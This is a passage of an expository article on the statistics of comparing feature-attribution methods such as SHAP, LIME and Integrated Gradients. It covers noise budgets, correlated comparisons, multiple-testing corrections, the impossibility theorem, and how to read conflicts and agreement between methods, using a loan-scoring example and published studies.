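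*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how this affects margins of error for global SHAP scores. If someone plugs a trained model into the SHAP formula and averages the results, the model's errors bias the average. The usual confidence interval would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than $1/\sqrt n$ as the dataset grew, a rate that flexible models can't achieve. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms to remove the bias. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so for the mean absolute SHAP score they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

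That problem doesn't arise when two methods are compared on a fixed, trained model. The goal is only to explain the model's output, so there is no modelling error to correct.

Adding comparisons also does not reduce the effect of which agreement score is chosen. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues made 90,000 comparisons between SHAP runs, and top-three overlap and Euclidean distance still gave opposite impressions of how stable the explanations were. Adding more borrowers would make each result more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

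### When a fixed budget is spread over more instances

Adding an applicant can lower the quality of the other explanations when computing time is limited. LIME and KernelSHAP run the model many times for each explanation, so a user with a fixed number of runs has to choose between explaining more applicants and explaining each one more accurately.

Let each method have a budget of $B$ model runs for $n$ applicants. Each explanation then gets $B/n$ runs. If a single run contributes a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise variance of an attribution is

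$$s^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{B/n}=\frac{\sigma^2 n}{B}$$

Two methods that would agree exactly with unlimited runs differ by $1.13s$ on average, so the average absolute difference due to noise alone is

$$1.13\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac nB}$$

Quadrupling the number of applicants doubles it. Here the claim that adding comparisons makes a measurement worse is correct.

The conflict rate suffers as well. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 points, the budget is 100,000 runs per method, and the two top features are truly 2 points apart for every applicant under both methods. The methods have no real disagreement, so any conflict over the main reason comes from noise:

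| Applicants | Runs per explanation | Noise in each attribution | Average absolute difference | Conflict rate from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | almost 0% |
| 500 | 200 | 0.7 points | 0.8 points | 4% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 2.2 points | 2.5 points | 39% |

With 5,000 applicants, the standard error of the conflict rate is only 0.7 percentage points. The user would get a precise estimate of 39%, even though the two methods agree on every applicant.

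These figures are derived, but there is evidence that explanations based on few model runs are this unreliable. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) tested KernelSHAP on 500 texts per dataset. With 25 to 200 altered copies of each text, a range the paper describes as practical to compute and common, the rank correlation between two KernelSHAP runs was only 0.16. If two different methods were both that noisy, their rankings would correlate at about 0.16 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

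### Why signed averages are different

Spreading the budget thinly does no harm if the only goal is a signed average. Each observed difference $d_i$ now varies for two reasons: applicants differ, with variance $\tau^2$, and both explanations contain noise, with variance $2s^2$ in total. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{2\sigma^2n}{B}\right)=\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{B}$$

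The noise term depends on the total budget and no longer on $n$. Adding applicants makes each explanation noisier but also gives more explanations to average over, and the two effects cancel exactly. The first term keeps shrinking as $n$ grows, so it's best to explain as many applicants as possible, however roughly. The cancellation assumes that each explanation uses its own random draws.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which scores features by how much they contribute to a model's accuracy across a dataset. A feature's SAGE value equals the average of its SHAP values when those values explain the model's error on each instance. It can be computed by explaining many instances accurately and averaging the results, but SAGE's algorithm instead takes one rough sample from one randomly chosen instance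 at a time. The paper measured how much computation this can save.

Both approaches reached the correct values, but averaging accurate explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that accepting less accurate individual explanations would narrow the gap, but add that those barely converged explanations would be useless on their own. A user who reduced the number of model runs this way could report the global average but couldn't tell an individual applicant why they were refused.

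One run per explanation isn't enough when averaging absolute differences, because noise in either direction can make them larger. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, studied the general problem of averaging a function of noisy estimates. If the function is linear, as it is for a signed average, one sample per estimate is enough. If it is curved or kinked, like the absolute value, the average is generally biased, and removing the bias requires more runs per explanation as well as more instances.

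An intermediate number of applicants gives the most accurate estimate. Suppose the true differences between two methods are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise and budget are as in the table above. The typical error in the average absolute difference, counting both bias and sampling error, is 0.85 points with 50 applicants, 0.27 with 500 and 0.40 with 5,000. The error is smallest, about 0.20 points, at around 1,400 applicants with roughly 70 runs each.

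Rainforth and colleagues' results suggest that, for smooth functions, the number of instances should grow with the square of the number of runs per explanation. A budget eight times as large should therefore cover four times as many instances, with twice as many runs for each. Under weaker assumptions, their bound supports increasing both at the same rate. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), which estimates how much of a model's output variance comes from particular inputs, found that the best split depends on the quantity being estimated, so a user would need a small trial run to choose the split well.

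Computing several explanations per person can also help. Patel explained predictions for only 120 people but computed 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations for the main experiment, or 27 and 45 per person. Some of these were reruns to measure the noise floor, which would have been impossible with a single explanation for each of several thousand people. Goldwasser and Hooker found that how samples are divided within one explanation also matters. On 30 predictions from an income model, concentrating samples on features that were hard to rank gave more stable top-two and top-five rankings than dividing the same number equally among features.

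### Averages and single cases in a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared averaged and individual explanations with effects they measured directly. The features they studied are inside a language model rather than in a loan file. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder in this study has 32,768 features and describes one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

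They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The neural network used 116 of the features. They then used SHAP to attribute the classifiers' outputs to the features. To measure a feature's actual effect, they removed it from the language model's activity and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

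For each of 100 sentences, they compared these effects with the SHAP values for that sentence and with each feature's signed SHAP value averaged over 2,000 sentences. The table shows the average rank correlation with the measured effects, using only features active in the sentence.

| Classifier | Property of the effect | SHAP for the sentence | SHAP averaged over 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
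| Logistic regression | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Size | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The sentence's own values predicted direction better than the averages did in 88% of sentences for the logistic regression and 92% for the neural network. The averages were clearly better at predicting size for the neural network, but the difference for the logistic regression could be chance. The comparison had to be restricted to active features, because including inactive ones made the sentence's own values look far better at predicting size too. This happened largely because removing an inactive feature has no effect, and only the sentence's own values reflect which features are active.

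Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. For the logistic regression, the arithmetic of signed averages explains much of this. The averaged score of feature $j$ is

$$w_j\,(\text{average activation in 2,000 sentences}-\text{average activation in 100 reference sentences})$$

Both samples are random draws from the same collection of reviews, so the expected difference is zero for every feature, and any observed difference is sampling error. About 95% of the variance in that error comes from the 100 reference sentences, because an average over 100 has 20 times the variance of an average over 2,000. The sign of the score therefore depends mostly on which reference sentences happened to be drawn, and averaging over more sentences wouldn't fix this.

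This may also be why the correlations are negative instead of zero. A rare feature can easily be active in several more of the 100 reference sentences than expected, but it can't be active in fewer than zero. The largest errors therefore tend to make the reference average too high, which gives the score the opposite sign to the feature's weight. The size of the error still grows with the weight, so the averages can contain useful information about size even when their sign is wrong.

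The experiment also shows that averages can agree with one another without matching the measured effects. For the neural network, the averaged scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input had pairwise rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 across the 116 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a separate test that strengthened each feature instead of removing it. There, the scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects and slightly below zero with their direction. Part of this mismatch may arise because SHAP explained the classifier, while the test changed the language model.

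Here $n$ is the number of features compared. When Xie and Al-Moubayed first tested 20 random features, SHAP for the logistic regression had a correlation of −0.08 with the size of the effects. Over ten random sets of 20, the correlation averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and with all 116 features it was 0.24. These results fit the square-root rule, under which a correlation near zero has a standard error of roughly 0.23 for 20 items and 0.09 for 116. The negative result was probably due to chance in a small sample.

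They also checked single cases where they knew the cause of a change. They added a short phrase with a positive or negative word to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only such word from a sentence that had one. SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't in 79% of comparisons for the added phrases but only 52% for the deletions. Chance would give 50%. Averages over ordinary sentences wouldn't have revealed that difference. The results come from one language model, one layer and one task, so they support checking individual cases but don't show how large the problem is elsewhere.

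### Keeping some of the variation

Averaging over only an instance's neighbors is a middle option between one overall average and thousands of separate explanations. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) does this, which makes the explanation less sensitive to small changes in the input. However, an applicant's explanation then partly describes other people. If debt adds 15 points for each month's income owed up to two months and nothing beyond that, averaging gradients from both sides of the two-month mark might give 7.5, when the correct value is 15 for applicants below the mark and 0 for those above it.

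*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects a few explanations instead of averaging them. It treats each local explanation as a small formula and checks how well that formula predicts the model's output on every other instance. A formula covers an instance if its prediction falls within a chosen error, and the method repeatedly picks the formula that covers the most additional instances. In the debt example, it could keep one formula for applicants whose debt is below two months' income and another for those above. The selected set is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many instances as the best possible set of the same size, and in the paper's tests it came close to the best.

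Seppäläinen and colleagues found that, for many problems, as few as five explanations could replace hundreds with little loss of accuracy. They suggest comparing the sets selected from different explanation methods, which would show whether two methods divide the applicants into similar groups as well as whether their averages match. The approach works only for explanations that can make predictions on new instances, and the user must choose how much error to tolerate.

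## Comparisons that are not independent, and many tests at once

The standard errors in the previous section assume that the comparisons are independent. Real comparisons usually have something in common, so 5,000 of them can contain no more information than 50 independent ones. Running many statistical tests creates a separate problem, because some will show a difference by chance.

### What comparisons share

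A lender who compares two methods on 5,000 applicants normally uses one trained model for all of them. If the training data happened to give that model an unusually strong interaction, the methods will be more likely to conflict on many applicants at once.

The applicants often share SHAP's reference data too, because developers tend to draw one sample and reuse it. They can also share LIME's random draws. If the software restarts LIME with the same seed for every applicant, two applicants in the same bins get identical explanations, including the random error.

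Instances can also be dependent when the way the data is collected ties them together, as when one person files several applications. Schlegel and Hänsch's 450 radar images, for example, came from only eleven floods. Applicants who were chosen independently can be similar without causing this problem.

Suppose the lender draws 100 reference applicants once. As before, their average loan length is typically off by one month. In the lender's linear formula, every SHAP attribution to loan length is then off by one point in the same direction. Write the difference between two methods for applicant $i$ as $d_i=\mu+c+e_i$, where $\mu$ is the true average difference, $c$ is the shared error and $e_i$ varies independently between applicants. With variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average over $n$ applicants has variance

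$$\text{Var}(\bar d)=\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

Only the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. With $\sigma_e=10$ points and $\sigma_c=1$ point, the standard errors are:

| Applicants | Ignoring the shared error | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 points | 1.73 points |
| 500 | 0.45 points | 1.10 points |
| 5,000 | 0.14 points | 1.01 points |

With 5,000 applicants, a 2-point difference between the methods is only twice its standard error, although treating the comparisons as independent makes it appear to be 14 times its standard error. Drawing 400 reference applicants instead of 100 would halve the error that the comparisons share, but explaining more applicants would not reduce it.

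Whether $c$ counts as an error depends on the question. If the lender always uses these 100 reference applicants and only wants to know about its own letters, $c$ is part of the method. A shared error can also cancel when two methods are compared. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for a linear model when both use the same reference average, so an error in that average doesn't change the difference between them.

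### The effective number of comparisons

The correlation between any two comparisons is the share of the variance that they have in common, $r=\sigma_c^2/(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2)$. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one comparison, the formula above becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of comparisons, the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative:

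$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

A correlation of 0.02 seems negligible, but for a conflict rate of 10% it has these effects:

| Comparisons | Design effect | Effective number | Standard error if independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 25 | 4.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 500 | 10.98 | 46 | 1.3 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 100.98 | 50 | 0.4 points | 4.3 points |

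The effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 50 here.

If only comparisons within the same group are correlated, the design effect is $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the group size. The lender could therefore draw ten reference samples and use each for 50 applicants. This would reduce the design effect from 10.98 to 1.98, making the 500 comparisons equivalent to about 250 independent ones instead of 46. For the 450 flood images, a correlation of 0.1 within each flood would reduce the effective number to about 90.

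A developer with only one reference sample can't estimate $r$ from the results, because the shared error is the same in every comparison and looks like part of the true average. Estimating $r$ takes at least a few reference samples, or at least a few trained models when the shared error comes from the model.

### What a small standard error covers

In the first version of their paper, from February 2022, Krishna and colleagues reported standard errors of at most 0.009 for the average scores for the COMPAS neural network, calculated over 1,482 defendants. Replacing them with another 1,482 defendants from the same source would therefore usually change an average by less than 0.02.

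That calculation accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test defendants. They all came from one random split of the data, and their explanations all describe one neural network trained on the rest. The standard error doesn't include variation from retraining the network, using another dataset or changing a method's settings.

Results can change between versions of a paper by much more than the standard error. On news items, the 2022 version gives standard errors of at most 0.0025 and rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods. In the 2024 version, LIME's correlations average 0.27, a gap of at least 0.13, or more than 50 standard errors. Both versions cover 7,600 news items. On COMPAS, the number of method pairs with negative rank correlations for multiple defendants rose from 10 to 14. The cause could be a retrained model or a change in the calculations,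 and the standard error doesn't account for either.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend treating the trained model as random, because it depends on a random sample of training data. They simulated an outcome that one feature didn't affect, trained a random forest on 100 data points and plotted its average prediction against that feature. A single plot doesn't show how much the curve would change with new data, so they trained ten forests on ten new samples. They advise treating the model as random when the goal is to learn how the feature relates to the outcome in general, but someone who only wants to understand one particular model can keep it fixed.

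### Ten pairs from five runs

Five runs of SHAP form ten pairs, but each run belongs to four of them. If one run ranks debt first and the other four rank loan length first, four of the ten pairs disagree because of that single run.

Suppose SHAP ranks loan length first in 80% of runs for some applicant and debt first in the rest. Two runs then disagree 32% of the time. Five runs form ten pairs, and the number of pairs that disagree can only be 0, 4 or 6. This number has a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 1.5 for ten independent comparisons, so the ten pairs estimate the disagreement rate only about as precisely as four independent ones would.

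Hwang and colleagues state that the ten pairs they formed for each person are not independent. On German Credit, they report that the top three changed in 28% of 1,980 pairs, but those pairs come from only 198 people. The standard error would be 1.0 percentage points if all the pairs were independent, and 3.2 points if the ten pairs from each person always gave the same result.

The actual correlation within a person is somewhere between those extremes, and resampling whole people accounts for it without having to estimate it. Patel did this for 120 people:

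1. Draw 120 people at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all of each person's runs together and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error.

The median change in LIME's attribution for age between two runs was 0.0022, with a 95% interval of 0.0020 to 0.0024. Patel used the median of each person's repeated runs in the significance tests, so each person contributed one value.

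Resampling people doesn't account for errors that they all share. The design of Hwang and colleagues' experiment suggests that all 9,000 borrowers in Give Me Some Credit shared the same five samples of reference rows. If so, the 90,000 pairs contain only five draws of reference data. Resampling the borrowers would give a standard error of at most about 0.5 percentage points for the 49% of pairs with different top threes, but using five other reference samples might change that 49% by more.

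### Mitra and Gilpin's t-test

An early comparison of SHAP and LIME across many models shows how much assuming independence can matter. *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications* (Mitra and Gilpin, 2023) proposed a score called the Shreyan distance. Despite its name, the score measures similarity between rankings. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and gives more weight to differences near the top.

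Number the $x$ features in the order of the first method's ranking, so that this ranking is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $r(n)$ and $r^*(n)$ be the numbers in position $n$ of the two lists. The score is

$$d_s=1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}},\qquad d=\frac{1}{x^2}\sum_{n=1}^{x}(x-n+1)\,|r(n)-r^*(n)|$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible $d$, which is 1.6 for five features. If the second list is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the weighted differences are 5, 4, 0, 2 and 1. They sum to 12, so $d$ is 12/25 = 0.48 and the score is 0.7. Swapping only the top two features gives 0.775, and swapping only the bottom two gives 0.925. A complete reversal scores 0.1 rather than 0, because the middle feature keeps its position.

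The score is flawed because it depends on which method comes first. Suppose method A ranks loan length, debt and missed payment in that order, and method B ranks debt, missed payment and loan length. The score is 0.22 with A's numbering but 0 with B's.

Mitra and Gilpin compared SHAP and LIME on 64 models from the software library scikit-learn: 39 regression models, which predict a number, and 25 classification models, which predict a category. For each model, they generated an artificial dataset of 100 instances, trained the model and averaged the score over the instances. They did this three times per model, with a new dataset each time, giving 117 regression scores and 75 classification scores.

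| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.650 | 0.692 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.0134 | 0.0104 |

They then used a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The result was −2.58, with a p-value of 0.01, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal. Mitra and Gilpin concluded that the consistency of explanations depends on the learning task as well as the explanation methods.

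The test assumes equal variances and 192 independent scores. The variances are similar enough, and dropping the equal-variance assumption barely changes the result. Independence is more doubtful, because the three scores for each kind of model probably resemble each other. If those three scores have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, the test statistic shrinks to −1.83 and the p-value rises to about 0.07. A correlation above roughly 0.35 would make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

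The models are also related to one another. For example, Lasso, LassoCV, LassoLars and LassoLarsCV are different ways of fitting the same kind of linear formula. The list includes two dummy models that ignore the features. Their attributions are all zero, so any score for them depends on how the software breaks ties.

The assumption matters because Mitra and Gilpin's conclusion is about regression and classification in general, and the 64 kinds of model are their sample for that conclusion. It would be harmless if they only wanted to know about these kinds of model on this kind of artificial data, because the models would then be fixed and only the new datasets would add random variation.

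Even a valid test might not support that conclusion, because the tasks probably also differed in their number of features. The published code uses scikit-learn's data generators with their default settings, which create 100 features for regression, 90 of them irrelevant, and 20 for classification, 16 of them irrelevant. Unless Mitra and Gilpin's software overrode those defaults, the number of features could explain the difference in scores just as well as the task could. More repeats would give a more precise estimate of the difference but wouldn't separate these two explanations.

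### Fifteen pairs, ninety tests

Suppose a developer wants to know whether methods conflict more often on refused applicants than on approved ones. Six methods form 15 pairs, so the developer runs 15 tests. A test at the 5% level finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. If the tests are independent and no pair has a real difference, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^{15}\approx 54\%$$

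With six agreement scores for each pair, there are 90 tests, and the chance of at least one false positive rises to 99%. Molnar and colleagues do the same calculation for 50 features tested for importance and get 92%.

Tests on pairs of methods aren't independent, because each method belongs to five pairs and all six scores use the same explanations. False findings therefore tend to cluster, which usually makes the chance of at least one lower than it would be with independent tests (54% for 15 tests and 99% for 90). The expected number of false findings doesn't change, at 0.75 for 15 tests and 4.5 for 90.

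The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests $m$. With 15 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a test counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/15 ≈ 0.0033. The chance of at least one false finding can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it is at most 15 × (0.05/15) = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. It never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni.

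The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. It looks for the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts all findings up to that one. The table applies the three methods to invented p-values for the 15 pairs, where the seven not listed are all above 0.1:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
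|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 0.0037 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 0.012 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 0.016 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 0.030 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | 0.0233 |
| 0.045 | 0.0033 | 0.0063 | 0.0267 |

Without a correction, the developer would report eight differences. Bonferroni accepts two, Holm four and Benjamini-Hochberg six.

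Holm suits a developer who will act on each finding and wants to avoid even a single false one, for example before telling a regulator that two particular methods treat refused applicants differently. Bonferroni protects against the same error, and its main advantage is that it is simple. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search through all 90 combinations for those that deserve a closer look, where a few false leads do little damage. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Holm's holds under any kind of dependence, and Patel chose it because the tests in that study shared the same people and comparison condition.

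Molnar and colleagues simulated the effect of correcting for multiple tests. Two features influenced the outcome, and up to 998 others did not. Without a correction, the number of irrelevant features that appeared important grew considerably as the researchers added more. With the Bonferroni correction, it grew only modestly, and the two real features still appeared important. However, this correction can miss weaker effects.

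The number of tests should include every analysis the developer tried. Someone who tries six scores and reports only the one with a significant result has run six tests. If a test ignores dependence between instances and its p-value is too small as a result, correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix that error. If every test had a design effect of 2, the smallest p-value in the table would be about 0.018 instead of 0.0008, and none of the 15 would pass any of the three corrections.

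### Significant but trivial differences

A large number of instances creates the opposite danger, because even a trivial difference becomes significant. Suppose two methods conflict on 10% of approved applicants and 11% of refused ones. If the sample rates match these exactly and the comparisons are independent, the p-values are:

| Applicants in each group | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
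|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 points | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | below 0.000001 |

The difference is one percentage point in every row. A correction for many tests wouldn't remove the last result, because the difference is real. To avoid overrating that result, the developer can decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then report an interval as well as a p-value. With 50,000 applicants in each group, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points. If the lender would act only on a difference of at least 5 points, the result shows that the groups are similar enough.

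Smaller samples can have this problem too when the measurements are consistent. Patel says significance is easy to reach with 120 people measured under both conditions. Six tests compared the effect of age bins on LIME with LIME's noise floor. Five were significant after Holm's correction, but in three of those five the effect was smaller than the noise.

### Choosing the number of instances, reruns and models

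The right numbers depend on what the result is supposed to cover. Suppose someone trains $M$ models, explains $n$ different applicants with each and runs each explanation $R$ times. The average difference between two methods then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{Mn}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{MnR}$$

where the three standard deviations describe variation between models, applicants and reruns. Say they are 2, 10 and 5 points, and there is time for 3,000 explanations per method:

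| Models | Applicants per model | Runs per applicant | Standard error for one particular model | Standard error for models of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 600 | 5 | 0.42 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 600 | 1 | – | 0.92 |
| 20 | 150 | 1 | – | 0.49 |

A lender studying only the model it uses should explain that model's predictions for as many applicants as possible and train no other models. A claim about neural networks in general requires several trained networks, even if that means explaining predictions for fewer applicants with each one.

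Reruns add little to the precision of an average, but they are the only way to measure the noise floor. The relative error of an estimated standard deviation is roughly $1/\sqrt{2k}$, where $k$ is the number of runs beyond each person's first, summed over people. Two runs for each of 50 people therefore give the typical noise to within about 10%. Five runs for a single applicant give that applicant's own noise to within about 35%, and 20 runs give it to within about 16%.

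For a conflict rate $p$ and a desired 95% margin $h$, the number of instances is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}\times\text{design effect}$$

Estimating a rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 independent comparisons. With one reference sample and a correlation of 0.02, the effective number of comparisons can't exceed 50, however many applicants are included. Sixteen reference samples with 50 applicants each would be enough.

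Explaining fewer borrowers with more reference samples can even save time. One run of Hwang and colleagues' SHAP explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs took about five days. If the time is proportional to the number of borrowers, explaining 400 of them with 20 reference samples would take about 21 hours. The margin of error from sampling borrowers would widen to at most 5 percentage points, but the result would include 20 reference samples instead of five.

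## What to conclude and do when methods conflict

With enough applicants and reference samples, a lender can measure precisely how often two methods conflict, but it will still have individual applicants for whom the methods give different main reasons for refusal. Some researchers and practitioners see such a conflict as a defect. Others expect conflicts because the methods measure different things, and some treat them as useful information about the model.

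### Defect, difference or clue

One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues complained that explanations should at least agree on the most important features and their order, but don't. The interviewee who had seen a bankruptcy count both for and against a loan denial said the prediction was trustworthy under one explanation but not the other. The best argument for expecting agreement is that people use explanation methods because they can't read the model themselves, so when two explanations conflict, they have nothing to check them against. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for methods to find "the true explanation" and more likely that they produce "differently false" ones.

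There may be no single true explanation. The gradient and SHAP can conflict on the lender's linear formula even though both describe it perfectly. In practice, though, someone who receives two rankings without the settings used to produce them has no good reason to prefer either.

Sarpong and Commey expect conflicts for this reason. So do Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), who write in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that a model's decision generally has no "true internal reason". Each method must rely on its own assumptions about what importance means. For example, SHAP's attribution to loan length depends on the comparison group, and each value is correct for its own group.

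However, explanations can conflict even when they are meant to answer the same question. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, for example, two runs of SHAP often ranked different features first. Software errors and unsuitable reference data can also cause conflicts. A user who assumes that all conflicts are harmless would not look for these problems.

Conflict between methods is most clearly informative when they differ in only one setting. Laberge and colleagues proved that if two methods use the same reference data but credit different shares of interactions, a conflict means the model contains interactions. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) treats disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and gives less weight to the parts of an image on which methods differ.

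Most conflicts are harder to interpret, because LIME and SHAP usually differ in several settings at once. For example, they conflict on the lender's original formula, which has no interactions, so a developer would be wrong to take that conflict as a sign of interactions. Conflict is most informative to someone who controls the settings, while an applicant who sees only the results has more reason to regard it as a defect.

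### Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Agreement between methods supports their shared answer only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose the lender has settled on one question, and each of two methods gives the correct main reason for 80% of applicants. Suppose also that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of four other features.

If the errors are independent, both methods are right 64% of the time and give the same wrong reason 1% of the time. So they agree on 65% of applicants, and the shared answer is right in 98% of those cases.

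Now suppose that unsuitable reference data lead both methods to the same wrong reason for 15% of applicants, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each method is still right for 80% of applicants. The methods now agree more often, on 90% of applicants, but their shared answer is right less often, in only 83% of those cases.

LIME and KernelSHAP, one of the pairs that agree best, both run the model on artificial inputs and fit a weighted linear formula, so an input that misleads one may mislead the other. Goethals and colleagues mention an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attacker modifies a biased model to detect artificial inputs and treat them differently from real people's data. LIME and SHAP then both return harmless-looking explanations, while the model's predictions for real people remain biased.

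Methods can also fail together without an attacker. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's language-model experiment, averaged scores from three methods agreed much better with one another than with the measured effects.

When methods agree, the choice between them matters less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* reasonably calls this a "sanity check". If every method a lender might plausibly use ranks loan length first, the letter will give the same reason whichever one the lender picks.

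### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed somewhat. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better at this than random guessing.

Their theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on the reference data. Linearity means that when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

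Three invented models with one feature show the problem. The applicant owes two months' income, the reference applicant owes nothing, and the score follows a straight line between the values shown:

| Model | Score at no debt | At one month's income | At two months' income | SHAP value of debt | Effect of paying off half a month's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 | −7.5 |
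| B | 0 | 45 | 30 | 30 | +7.5 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 30 | 0 | −7.5 |

SHAP gives debt the same attribution in models A and B, but paying off some debt lowers the applicant's score in A and raises it in B. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, yet debt's attribution is 30 in A and 0 in C. Integrated Gradients gives the same values as SHAP.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the class of models is flexible enough. For any behavior near the instance and any attribution, some model has both. Now take any rule that uses only the attributions to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models that rise, and specificity its lowest chance over all models that fall. Then

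$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss gets 0.5 for each, so no rule of this kind can guarantee more than a coin toss does.

The theorem applies only when there is reference data outside the range of changes that the question covers, and when the models can bend as B and C do, which neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models. With a linear model, anyone who knows the applicant's value for a feature and the reference average can calculate the feature's weight from its SHAP value, unless the applicant's value equals the average.

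It also doesn't show that the SHAP values are wrong. In all three models, the SHAP value is exactly the difference between this applicant's score and the score of someone with no debt. It doesn't show how the score changes between those two debt levels.

Other methods fall outside the theorem. The plain gradient, for example, is neither complete nor dependent on reference data. It reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but it can fail for larger ones. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all possible models, while a lender has one trained model, which may be far from that worst case.

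Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. They proved that for random curves of the form $ax^n-x$, under certain conditions, a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 instances per network. They moved each tested feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions to see which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

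SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing on almost every dataset. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

Some of the failure to predict direction probably comes from the test itself, in which an attribution above a threshold counted as a prediction that the output would rise with the feature. Even in a linear model, a SHAP value has the wrong sign whenever the feature's value is below its reference average. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when its baseline is the average, but not when it is each feature's minimum, because no value lies below the minimum. In the experiments, Integrated Gradients generally did better with the minimum, but often still not much better than chance.

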